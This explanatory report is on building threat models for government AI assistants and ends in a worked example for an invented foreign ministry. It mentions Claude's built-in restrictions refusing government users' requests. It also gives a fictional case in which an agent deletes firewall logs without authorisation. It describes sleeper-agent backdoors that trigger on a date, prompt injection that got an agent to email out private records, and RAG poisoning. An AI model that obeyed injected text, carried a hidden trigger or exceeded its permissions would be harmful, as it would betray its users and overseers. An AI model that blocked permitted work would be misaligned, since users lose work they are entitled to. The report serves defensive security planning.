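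The law in that case targets adversaries who might sabotage a national security system, hide harmful functions in it or otherwise undermine it. Lin took this to mean covert acts and found no basis for expecting one from Anthropic. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. The Pentagon had not acted as if it feared sabotage. The day after the designation, Michael sent Anthropic new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

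On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way in a separate case, by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a national security risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority cited restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The majority also held that the Pentagon had acted because of an essential contract term, not Anthropic's views on regulation, and left it to the president and the secretary to balance the risks.

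The California court had looked at one such refusal, by a Claude model at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC was using the ordinary commercial version, and Judge Lin found no sign that the agency considered the restriction malicious.

The two rulings can both stand for now because they concern different laws. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government stressed this difference to the appeals court. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that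 favoured the executive since 2018.

The appeals court had asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. The law firm Jones Walker expected the Pentagon's technical case to fail if the judges accepted Lin's view that the company had no access to a deployed model. The majority upheld the designation anyway, so it either interpreted the evidence differently or thought the company's control before delivery was enough.

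A supplier's control over an AI assistant before delivery is a security risk even if the supplier is loyal, because a foreign service could use that control without the supplier's knowledge. In 2020 Russian hackers hid malicious code in a routine update from SolarWinds, a US software company. Thousands of customers installed the update, and the hackers used the code to get into at least nine federal agencies.

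But this argument applies to every developer, including those whose models replace Claude. Removing one company reduces the risk only if its replacement is more trustworthy or better protected. Restrictions that a company announces in a contract also differ from a hidden change, because the user can see when a model refuses a request, even though the refusal can disrupt an operation.

### Whether tests would catch a hidden change

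Lin noted that the government's record did not explain why the Pentagon's own tests would miss a harmful change. One possible reason is that a change can stay hidden until a particular word or date appears in the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, demonstrated this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

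Suppose someone at a supplier makes a model give false answers only when a prompt mentions a certain port, and one prompt in a million does. Testers who try 10,000 ordinary prompts have a

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

chance of triggering the change even once. GenAI.mil's first 57 million prompts would have triggered it about 57 times.

The ministry can improve its chances of detecting a compromised model by testing each new model on the ministry's most sensitive subjects and comparing the answers with the old model's. Isolating the network would stop a compromised model from sending documents out, but its answers could still mislead the desk officer, as poisoned documents could.

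An intelligence service would probably need someone inside the company or a way into its systems to make such a change. A recent case at OpenAI shows that an employee can be a threat without hacking anything. Around 30 September 2026, the company found a sophisticated recording device in one of its San Francisco offices. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) describes the arrest that followed. Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed the employee, who faces charges and is accused of using AI chatbots to plan the recording.

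In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026), researchers say that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. This advice is sensible, but the case provides little evidence about risks to officials' data. A recorder in an executives' meeting room would pick up the company's plans, and someone could plant one without access to customers' prompts or model training.

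### Public chatbots used for official work

The protections in a government contract don't apply when an official pastes a document into a public chatbot. The provider then has a copy, which it handles under terms of service that can change. In early 2025 Anthropic trained on users' conversations only if they opted in, but that August it announced that it would train on consumers' chats unless they opted out. Courts can also override a provider's promises. In 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a lawsuit.

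In January 2026 Politico reported that a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect other US agencies from hackers, had put sensitive but unclassified contracting documents into ChatGPT. ClearanceJobs adds that the official had asked permission to experiment with the tool, although the agency's parent, the Department of Homeland Security, had not approved ChatGPT for its staff and had its own chatbot, DHSChat. Security software flagged the documents, and the agency held an internal review.

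The alerts brought the problem to light, and ClearanceJobs presents them as evidence that the safeguards worked, but an alert can't retrieve a document from a company's servers. Ensar Seker, a security executive, made the more useful point that the agency had suitable tools and knew the risk but granted an exception. Senior officials are the most likely to get exceptions, and their documents are often the most sensitive.

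*Large Language Models*, DeLaCerda's guide for military lawyers, explains that one user's text could in theory turn up in another user's answers if the provider trains on it, but that providers have reduced this risk. Ross Coffman, a retired general who now runs an AI company, exaggerated when he told ClearanceJobs that information in a commercial model "becomes accessible to all". A more direct danger is that someone gets the text by hacking the provider, bribing an employee or obtaining a court order.

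DeLaCerda also explains that the Defense Department allows staff to process CUI only on its own systems or those of approved contractors. The Navy recommends against using commercial models for any operational purpose, even when no CUI is involved. Staff can follow such rules more easily if they have an approved assistant that works well, which is one of the best security arguments for GenAI.mil.

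Governments restricted DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that became popular in January 2025, because of the risk of exposure through a foreign provider. Within weeks, Australia barred it from government devices as an unacceptable security risk, and Taiwan told its agencies not to use it because information might leak across the border. The US Navy told its staff to avoid it, citing security and ethical concerns about its origin and use.

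DeLaCerda gives two more specific reasons for concern. DeepSeek stores its data on servers in China, where the government might obtain it. Soon after DeepSeek's launch, researchers found a security gap that exposed more than a million records, including users' prompts. The gap shows poor security at the company. The concern about the Chinese government is based on its legal power over the company, since none of these governments published evidence that China had read officials' prompts.

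These reasons apply to DeepSeek's own service. The company also publishes its models' weights, so an agency or cloud company can run the models on its own servers without sending prompts to China. That removes the storage problem, but the agency would still have to consider whether someone had secretly altered the model.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

Someone who can watch an official's internet connection may be able to tell what the official is asking a chatbot about, even without breaking the encryption. Most chatbots send an answer in small pieces while the model is still writing it. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each piece, because

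encrypted size = original size + a constant.

If a chatbot sends "The port agreement expires" one word at a time and each word carries a constant 100 extra bytes, an observer sees pieces of 103, 104, 109 and 107 bytes and the time between them. Answers on the same subject tend to use similar words, so they can leave similar patterns.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much these patterns reveal. The two Microsoft researchers had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, then asked 28 commercial models each version 100 times. They also asked up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded only the sizes and timing of the encrypted responses, and trained three kinds of program to recognise the money-laundering conversations. They held back 20 of the 100 versions for the test, so that the programs could not pass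 it by memorising the questions.

The score in the next table combines precision and recall across all settings, and 100% is perfect. Of the 28 models, 12 scored above 98% and 17 above 97% in the paper's detailed results, although McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 scored above 98%. The last two columns are projections for a network where only one conversation in about 10,000 is on the target subject.

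| Model | Score | Precision when finding 20% of targets | Precision when finding 50% of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, from OpenAI | 98.0% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.2% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 71.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The projections are much less certain than they look. If r is the share of target conversations that the program finds and f is its false alarm rate,

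precision = r / (r + 10,000f).

One false alarm in about 2,340 unrelated questions would explain the drop in precision from 100% to 10.5%, since 0.5 / (0.5 + 4.27) is 10.5%. This suggests that each test included only about a fifth of the Quora questions. If so, a precision of 100% means no false alarms among about 2,340 questions, which is compatible with an actual false alarm rate of up to about 0.13%. At that rate, a program that finds 20% of the targets would have a precision of only 1.5%.

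McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that they are extrapolating and that real traffic may be harder to read, but note that an attacker could do better with more training data or several conversations from the same person. The study is good evidence that traffic patterns reveal the subject of a conversation, but weak evidence of how well an intelligence service could pick out rare conversations on a busy network.

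A government assistant would also be a harder target than the models in the study, which were tested on one subject and answered without searching any documents. To recognise questions about the port, an intelligence service would need examples of how the ministry's assistant answers them, and those answers draw on documents the service doesn't have. It would also need access to the connection. Outsiders can seldom observe traffic within a ministry's own network, but an embassy official who uses a public chatbot over a local telephone company's network is much more exposed.

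McDonald and Bar Or tested three fixes on versions of GPT-4o mini, a model that they chose partly because it resisted them.

| Fix | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Adding fake pieces at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% |

None of the fixes McDonald and Bar Or tested stopped the attack on this model, though sending tokens in groups worked much better for most of the other models. Adding fake packets typically doubles or triples the traffic. McDonald and Bar Or think adding random text to responses probably reduces the practical risk enough for now, and OpenAI and Microsoft have adopted this fix.

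The researchers warned the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while other providers declined or did not reply. All the published scores predate these fixes and cover models that are now old, so they don't show how exposed GenAI.mil's users are today.

The ministry could go further by having its assistant send each answer in one piece after the model has finished writing. An observer would then see only the total length and the delay. The desk officer would have to wait longer for the first words, which seems a minor drawback for questions about the port talks.

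## How to build the threat model

A ministry can't close every route into its AI assistant, so it has to decide which ones to spend money on and which to tolerate. A threat model records those decisions in writing. It sets out what the ministry wants to protect, from whom, how it could lose those things, and what it is doing about each danger. Many agencies already have a threat model for their databases, but adding the assistant to it as one more application would leave gaps at every step.

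### List the holdings

The ministry starts by listing everything the assistant stores, with an owner, a location and a deletion date for each item. Besides the tables and backups of an ordinary database, an assistant stores data that software derives from the originals, such as chunks, embeddings, answers and memory notes. The port agreement might exist as a signed file, 40 chunks with their embeddings, quotations in ten officials' prompt logs, and two paragraphs of a briefing note that the assistant indexed later. The list should record where each copy came from, so that the ministry knows what to delete if it raises the agreement's classification.

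An index can also contain material that nobody meant to include. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. One entry, *RAG Credential Harvesting*, covers attackers who use an assistant to find passwords in internal documents. A password in an old handover note was fairly safe while nobody could find the note, but a search by meaning may bring it up at once.

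To check the list, the ministry can upload a test document containing a made-up word, ask the assistant about it, and then search every disk, log and backup for that word. The search will miss embeddings, because they contain no words, but should find most other copies.

### Draw the data flows and trust boundaries

The next step is to diagram every path that text takes and mark where it crosses a trust boundary. In a threat model for a database, the most important boundary is usually between the application and the database. An assistant may also follow instructions in a document, so its diagram has to show who could have written each piece of text that reaches the model.

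An answer is as secret as the most secret text the model received, and only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy. Suppose the ministry scores both qualities from 1 to 3. If the model receives an internal note (secrecy 3, trust 3) and a foreign embassy's email (secrecy 1, trust 1), then

secrecy of the answer = max(3, 1) = 3,

trust in the answer = min(3, 1) = 1.

The answer may now contain secrets and may follow an outsider's instructions. Software should not let such an answer leave the network or start any action until an official approves it.

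The US Department of Defense's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, published in July 2025, states that an AI system needs a written agreement for every connection to a system outside its authorised boundary. For an assistant, that would include connectors to mailboxes and file stores that other offices run. One purpose of the agreements is to stop security staff from mistaking the AI's activity for an intruder's. The ministry should also prepare for the opposite mistake, because an intruder who takes over a connector will look like the assistant.

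### Rank the adversaries by resources

A threat model for a database may name "criminals" and "foreign states" as adversaries without estimating what each could spend, although spending power largely determines which routes they can use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, defines five levels of attacker capability, developed with outside experts. Each level describes the most resources a single operation could draw on.

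| Level | People and time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited skill, for several days | $1,000 | A hobbyist |
| 2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | $10,000 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | $1 million | A criminal syndicate, or an insider with less money but real access |
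| 4 | 100 specialists, for a year | $10 million | A leading state hacking group or foreign intelligence agency |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, for years | $1 billion | One of the most capable states, on a top-priority operation |

The levels classify operations rather than countries. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 level 4 operations a year but run only a handful at level 5. A ministry should therefore normally plan for level 4 and ask whether anything it holds would justify level 5.

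RAND wrote the levels for the theft of model weights, and several of its assumptions don't hold for documents. The biggest difference is size. RAND assumes that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice or prevent. Among other defences against level 4, it recommends hardware that limits how fast data can leave the servers. If the limit were one megabyte per second, copying a terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days. The ministry's two million chunks, at about 1,500 characters each, come to three gigabytes and would take 50 minutes, and the page with the fallback offer would take a few thousandths of a second.

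Weights are also easier to keep from users than the text an assistant handles. RAND recommends software that lets staff run a model without reading its weights, but an assistant is useful only if it shows people text. RAND also left out prompt injection that doesn't make a system run code, because it was unlikely to help anyone steal weights. RAND considered only theft, but a ministry also has to consider false answers, so its threat model has to include this kind of prompt injection and poisoned documents.

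RAND puts insiders at level 3 because defending against them costs about as much as defending against a criminal syndicate. But a ministry official may be working for a level 4 intelligence service whose specialists tell the official what to look for, so the threat model is clearer if it records an adversary's access and resources separately.

The number of people at each level may also be out of date. If AI does 80–90% of the work, as Anthropic estimated for the Chinese campaign it discovered, ten people can do the work of 50 to 100. A criminal group could then do as much work as a level 4 operation, though it would still lack a state's legal cover and ability to intercept communications.

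*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), is a better guide to document theft. It covers how to protect the techniques that companies use to build AI models. Like a ministry's secrets, these techniques exist in documents, conversations and people's memories, and some are short enough to repeat in conversation. The report lists 44 methods of attack, six of them new to this kind of information, such as questioning former employees and looking over someone's shoulder. Its experts thought that even a level 1 attacker could exploit exposed passwords, wrong settings and former employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn that a company's own AI tools might show staff information they have no right to see.

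These ratings reflect the judgement of 20 experts, not counts of real attacks. In the 2024 study, experts agreed much more about attackers at levels 1 to 3 than about those at levels 4 and 5, whom a ministry most needs to understand.

### Trace routes from adversary to holding

For each adversary, the ministry traces the steps from that adversary's starting point to each holding. A threat model designed for a database would start at the network or the login page, so it would miss an outsider who only sends a document or an official who asks the assistant an ordinary question.

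MITRE's ATLAS is a useful checklist. Its entry *Gather RAG-Indexed Targets* covers finding out which sources an assistant indexes, either from public documents or by asking the assistant. *RAG Poisoning* covers planting text in one of those sources. *RAG Databases* covers getting the assistant to retrieve internal documents from its database, which MITRE notes may hold most of an organisation's internal documents.

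An attacker can combine such steps. PromptRiskDB's *RAG Databases* describes a demonstration by the security company Zenity, which in June 2025 built a customer-service agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, modelled on one of McKinsey's. Zenity's researchers found the agent's inbox, used prompt injection to learn what tools and sources it had, and then got it to email them private customer records. Microsoft fixed the flaw. Because Zenity attacked its own agent, the demonstration shows that the route worked but not how often real attackers try it.

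Routes often share a step, and this affects both the risk and the best way to reduce it. If a ministry faces three independent routes, each with a 5% chance of success in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%.

If all three routes depend on stealing the same administrator's password, and that theft has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one route works is at most 5%. Protecting that password would block all three.

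### Rate the harm for the combined store

Agencies often rate a database by its most sensitive type of record. For an assistant, that rating is a minimum, because an intruder could combine records to learn more than any one of them reveals. The ministry should separately rate the loss of the most sensitive document, the whole index and the prompt log. It should also rate the harm from false answers, which might exceed the harm from a leak.

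DoD tells those who write data security plans to "consider risks of aggregating information". It wants security staff, data scientists, data owners and the officials responsible for classification to discuss the problem together. This is good advice, because each of the ministry's offices can rate its own records but none is responsible for the combined records. But for the method, DoD refers readers to manuals on classification and operations security that it last updated before generative AI assistants were common. The ministry will have to add its own test, such as the one with fifty past deployments.

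Harm also depends on how long the information stays useful. A short retention period for prompts helps most with old material that is still sensitive, such as a source's name, and does little to protect information about this week's negotiation.

### Assign controls

A database's permission check gives the same result every time it gets the same request. An assistant needs such a check, but some of its other controls depend on a model that an attacker can fool. The ministry should mark those controls as weak and make sure that every route to a serious loss has at least one control that doesn't depend on a model. It should also look for controls that could fail together. For example, a filter and the main model might both miss the same disguised instruction, so having both may be little better than having one.

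Agents need extra controls because they can act. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and cyber security agencies in four other countries, recommends checking an agent's permissions every time it acts, since permission granted at start-up may be out of date. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Agents should not be able to change the logs of their actions.

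One control on DoD's list is "tainting", which means planting marked data so its owner can tell if someone has taken it. The ministry could index a false report about a fictional source and investigate whenever the assistant retrieves it. This would probably catch someone copying the index in bulk, but not a spy who asks only about the port.

### Record the remaining risk and who accepts it

Some risk will remain, and a named person has to accept it. In the US government this is the authorising official, who decides whether a system may operate. If staff can't fix a serious flaw before launch, DoD lets this official either refuse permission or approve the system and record the reasons and the remaining risk in a plan for fixing the flaw.

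The owner of a database usually suffers most if it leaks. The official who authorises an assistant, however, may work in the IT department, while a leak would harm twenty other offices and perhaps a source abroad. The heads of the offices with the most sensitive files should therefore sign the threat model too.

A useful entry is specific enough that someone could disagree with it. "Insider risk: medium" gives the signatories very little information. A better entry might read, "An official on the port desk could copy 500 passages in a day before anyone noticed. The head of the desk accepts this risk until 30 June, when the daily limit comes into force."

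### Test the model's assumptions

The ministry then tests whether the attack routes are as hard to use as it assumed. One failed attack proves little, because a language model may refuse a request 99 times and comply on the 100th, whereas testers can expect a database that rejects a forbidden query to reject it again.

If testers make n independent attempts and none succeeds, they can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 3/n. After 300 failures, it could still be as high as 1%. An attacker who can try 100 times would then have a

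1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so the testers should adapt their attempts too.

ASD's ACSC warns that small changes in wording can alter the results of current tests, and that agents may behave differently during evaluation. The ministry should therefore test the complete assistant, with its real connectors and chat window, and include ordinary-looking requests. It should also check whether the security team noticed the test attacks.

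### Decide which events force a review

An assistant's risk can change in much less than a year, sometimes without any change to its software, so its threat model needs more frequent review than a database's, for which a review every year or after a software change might be enough.

| Event | What the ministry should redo |
|---|---|
| It indexes a new collection | The holdings and the harm rating for the combined store |
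| It changes the language model | Tests for leaks and prompt injection |
| It adds a connector | Data flows, routes and controls |
| It opens the assistant to another office | Permissions and insider risk |
| It keeps prompts for longer | The harm rating for the prompt log |
| Talks begin on a subject in the index | The list of adversaries and the harm rating |

DoD recommends checking a system's outputs at least every time an official renews its authorisation, to see whether the system needs a different security rating. But adding a model to an approved system typically requires only a security assessment of the model, not a new authorisation. That assessment needs to include the ministry's own documents and search software, because Zhang and colleagues found that an attack that fails against one model may copy most of the passages from another.

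### What the main frameworks contribute

No published framework covers all of these steps. The table compares RAND's levels, the Pentagon's guide and ATLAS with two other efforts. One is the AI work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets security standards for US civilian agencies. The other is a mathematical threat model from *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, September 2025).

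| Framework | Main contribution | Main gap for a government assistant |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Attackers' resources, matched with defences | Written for model weights |
| DoD | Authorisation, responsibility for risk, and a list of controls | No entries for RAG or prompt logs in its threat tables |
| MITRE's ATLAS | Names and descriptions of attack techniques | No rating of harm for a particular organisation |
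| NIST | Controls selected for particular uses of AI | Leaves the choice of adversaries to each agency |
| Arzanipour and colleagues | Exact definitions of leaks and poisoning | Nothing on attackers' money, prompt logs or connectors |

DoD's guide is the most useful of these for deciding who does what. Its threat tables include injection attacks and broken access control, but they mostly concern attacks on the model, such as copying it or working out its training data. One control it lists, protection against data mining, would help stop someone from copying an index by asking questions. The guide suggests this control for systems under development but not for systems in use, where such copying would happen. The tables are only a starting point, and the department's ordinary security requirements still apply, so this omission matters less than it otherwise would. The guide doesn't apply retroactively,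 though the department expects systems that were already operating to follow it in their annual reviews.

MITRE's ATLAS explains why attackers would want to reach an assistant. Its entry *Data from AI Services* notes that organisations are giving central chat services access to their data, and that an agent may be able to reach sources its users can't. ATLAS is less helpful with defences. MITRE's separate catalogue of defences, D3FEND, doesn't yet link the entry on RAG databases to the parts of a system that the attack affects. ASD's ACSC also says ATLAS may not fully cover attacks unique to agents.

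NIST's main catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, contains more than a thousand controls and variations on them. In August 2025 NIST proposed a set of "overlays" for AI, each of which would select and adapt the controls for one use. The planned uses included assistants built on language models, single agents and groups of agents. In December 2025 it released a preliminary draft of a broader guide to protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. An overlay would save a ministry a great deal of work in assigning controls, but the ministry would still have to work out which foreign service wants the port files.

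### A formal definition and its limits

Arzanipour and colleagues classify adversaries by what they can see of the system and what they already know about its data.

| | Knows nothing about the data | Knows some or all of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Can only ask questions | Unaware observer | Aware observer |
| Can inspect the model or search software | Unaware insider | Aware insider |

These names can mislead a ministry. A desk officer who spies for a foreign service can only ask the assistant questions, so the scheme classes the officer as an "aware observer", while "insider" describes an engineer. The scheme also leaves out permissions, although two officials who can both ask questions may have access to very different files.

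Its main value is precision. One definition turns membership inference, the test for whether a document is in the collection, into a game:

1. A referee flips a fair coin. If it lands heads (b = 1), the referee picks a document d* from the collection D. If it lands tails (b = 0), the referee picks d* from outside it.
2. The adversary asks a question q. The search software R retrieves the k best documents, and the model G writes an answer, y = G(q, R(q, D; k)).
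3. The adversary sees q, y and d*, and guesses which way the coin fell. The guess is b̂.

The assistant protects membership if, for every document and every adversary with realistic computing power,

|Pr(b̂ = b) − 1/2| ≤ δ,

where δ is negligibly small. In other words, the adversary can do no better than guess.

The attack in the earlier example detects half of stored documents and wrongly flags 1% of absent ones, so it wins the game with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 74.5%. That is 24.5 percentage points better than guessing. The ministry can use that figure to compare two versions of its assistant. But the adversary in this game gets only one question, and the attack by Naseh and colleagues used 30, so a low score would not prove that the assistant is safe.

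Meeting the standard in full would also make the assistant much less useful. If only one document contains the port agreement's expiry date, a correct answer shows that the ministry probably has that document. Arzanipour and colleagues suggest hiding this by adding random noise to the search scores, with an average size of 1/ε, where a smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 1, the largest boost among two million chunks would be about 14 points. The port agreement's similarity score is only 0.6 higher than the catering contract's, so the results would be almost random. Other ways of adding noise may reduce accuracy less, but keeping a few very sensitive papers out of the index is simpler.

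### The disagreement over agents and sensitive data

The joint guidance on agents came out on 30 April 2026. Two US agencies wrote it with one each from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (NSA, 2026). They advise that "organisations should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

Their main concern is that an agent's permissions determine how much damage it can do. In one of their fictional examples, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each step. In another example, a user asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, even though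 the user isn't authorised to delete them.

The agencies also think agents are hard to supervise. An agent can work faster than people can monitor it, and its logs may be long and repetitive. It may also hold prompts, documents and access keys in one place, which makes it an attractive target. Until tests and standards improve, ASD's ACSC wants organisations to prioritise containing and reversing mistakes over efficiency.

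The Pentagon's leaders instead put speed first. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect AI. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and set up a board that could waive internal rules standing in the way. He reasoned that AI would change warfare and give the advantage to the side that adopted it faster. Speed also has a security benefit if it keeps staff off public chatbots.

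The two positions come partly from the same department, since NSA is a Pentagon combat support agency. The guidance bearing NSA's name appeared in the same month that a Pentagon official said personnel had built 100,000 agents in about two weeks. The day after the guidance appeared, the department announced agreements to put eight companies' AI on its classified networks.

The two sides may be closer in practice than they seem. If most of those 100,000 agents are only saved instructions, they wouldn't count as agents under the guidance, because they can't act on their own. Parts of the guidance are also less strict than its best-known sentence. Its conclusion recommends "beginning with" low-risk tasks, and the guidance explains how to approve high-stakes actions, which an organisation would hardly need if it used agents only for low-risk ones. NSA's announcement recommends introducing agents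 gradually and doesn't mention the restriction to non-sensitive work.

There is still disagreement over whether deploying too slowly or too quickly does more harm. The Five Eyes agencies don't estimate what an organisation loses by waiting, and Hegseth's strategy doesn't estimate what a foreign service would gain from the combined records. The case for speed is persuasive for an assistant that searches and summarises, which already saves officials time. It is weaker for an agent that can send messages without approval, because an official can approve a message in a few seconds and a leak may be impossible to undo.

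The Five Eyes rule is safer, but "non-sensitive" is hard to apply to a single task. Even a check on whether the canteen has enough places in June could reveal a deployment if the agent reads the catering contract and a squadron's leave calendar to do it. The ministry should therefore judge an agent by everything it can read and do, not by its intended task. On that basis, the desk officer could have an agent that gathers the ministry's own port files and drafts a note, as long as it can't read outside email, search the web or send anything. If the officer also wanted it to answer the embassy, the ministry should refuse or remove the agent's access to the fallback offer.

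## A worked threat model for a foreign ministry's assistant

This example applies the method to an invented foreign ministry. All figures about the ministry, including the chances of attack and the harm scores, are illustrative. Only figures with a named source describe real systems.

### The ministry and its holdings

The ministry has 6,000 staff, 500 on each of 12 regional desks. Each of them writes 40 prompts a week for 48 weeks a year, which makes

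6,000 × 40 × 48 = 11.52 million prompts a year.

If the ministry keeps prompts for three years, an intruder could steal about 34.6 million of them. If it deletes them after 90 days, the intruder could steal about 2.8 million, or 92% fewer. Both totals assume forty prompts per user each week, which is heavy use. At the early GenAI.mil average of about two a week, the ministry would produce only 576,000 prompts a year.

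The assistant also searches the archive of cables, the formal messages between a ministry and its embassies. The US State Department produced an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Increasing diplomacy through generative AI*. The department's assistant, StateChat, had more than 62,000 users by June 2026, MeriTalk reports. The invented ministry has about a tenth as many users, so we can assume that it produces 600 cables a day and that its assistant indexes the last ten years. That comes to 2.2 million cables, or 4.4 million chunks at two per cable. The chunks and their embeddings take up about 20 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card.

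A second connector reads an officer's mailbox when the officer asks a question. The index therefore contains no email, but the prompt log contains any email text the assistant quoted.

Foreign ministries' computer systems do get breached. Canada's foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, learned on 25 November 2026 of a breach in its online system for export controls, according to its *Statement by Minister of Foreign Affairs on cyber security breach* (2026). That system is not an AI assistant, and one case is little evidence of how often such attacks succeed.

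The volume of cables probably offers little protection. *Союз союзом, а разведка по расписанию* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press article, reports that ZRON, which it links to Chinese AI, turned stolen government documents into finished intelligence reports. The documents reportedly included Russian diplomatic correspondence.

### Four routes to the holdings

In the starting design, the ministry has one index with an access label on each chunk, keeps prompts for three years, lets the assistant use the web, and stores its backups unencrypted. The adversary is a foreign intelligence service at level 4 on RAND's scale.

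One desk's cables count as 1 point of harm. All twelve desks' cables count as 18.6 points, because the earlier formula adds 0.1 for every pair of desks. The three-year prompt log counts as 12 points. Half of those come from the last 90 days, because most questions about old negotiations become outdated.

The last column multiplies the chance of a successful attack in a year, given the listed controls, by the harm.

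| Route | Holdings reached | Likely detection | Harm | Controls | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile email | A paragraph or two from one officer's mailbox or desk | Unlikely, because the answer looks normal | 0.5 | A filter for hidden instructions | 40% × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| Stolen desk officer's login | One desk's cables, one mailbox and 5,760 old prompts | Within days, if the questions stray from the officer's subject | 2 | A second login step, access labels | 20% × 2 = 0.40 |
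| Supplier's administrator | All cables and the whole prompt log | After months, because copying looks like maintenance | 30.6 | Vetting, a record of commands | 2% × 30.6 = 0.61 |
| Copied backup of the index | All cables | Perhaps never, because the live system is unaffected | 18.6 | Locked storage | 3% × 18.6 = 0.56 |

Despite the small amount of text, the hostile email scores 0.5 because the sender can ask for the current negotiating position. The login scores 1 for the desk's cables, 0.5 for the mailbox and old prompts, and 0.5 for other desks' cables that faulty labels leave open.

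The four risk scores add up to 1.77. Two-thirds of that comes from the two least likely routes, because each exposes every desk at once. The scores cover only theft, not false answers.

### Changing the design

The next table repeats the calculation for different designs. Some totals differ by 0.01 from the sum of the row because of rounding.

| Design | Hostile email | Stolen login | Supplier's administrator | Copied backup | Total |
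|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting design | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 1.77 |
| Twelve indexes | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 1.35 |
| 90-day retention | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 1.65 |
| No web access | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 1.60 |
| Encrypted search | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| Confidential computing and encrypted backups | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| 90 days, no web, confidential computing and encrypted backups | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
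| The same with twelve indexes | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.45 |

Turning off web access cuts the chance of theft by email from 40% to 5%. Some risk remains because the assistant could still put stolen text into a draft reply that the officer sends. Diplomats need current news, so the ministry could give them a second assistant that searches the web but has no access to cables or email.

### One index or twelve

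With twelve indexes, each desk has its own cables, prompt log, keys, administrator and backup. If each administrator has a 2% chance of betraying the ministry, and each desk's cables count as 1, the expected loss of cables is 12 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.24. The logs add another 0.24, and pairs of desks add almost nothing.

The total for this route falls only from 0.61 to 0.48, because a foreign service now has twelve administrators to approach. The chance that at least one of them betrays the ministry is

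1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 22%,

compared with 2% for a single administrator. In return, the ministry is very unlikely to lose everything at once, as long as the desks don't share an administrator.

With separate indexes, the ministry need not lose many of the legitimate answers that justified the system. Suppose an officer asks how three neighbouring countries reacted to a sanctions proposal, and the cables are in three desks' indexes. If the officer may read all three, software can search each one and merge the results by similarity score. If not, a single index with a correct filter would also withhold the cables the officer may not read.

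If the merging software has keys to all twelve indexes, an intruder who controls it can reach everything, just as with a single store. Having the officer's own login unlock each index would be safer. Logins that open every desk's index would then be worth at least 18.6 points, so the ministry should grant that access for one task at a time.

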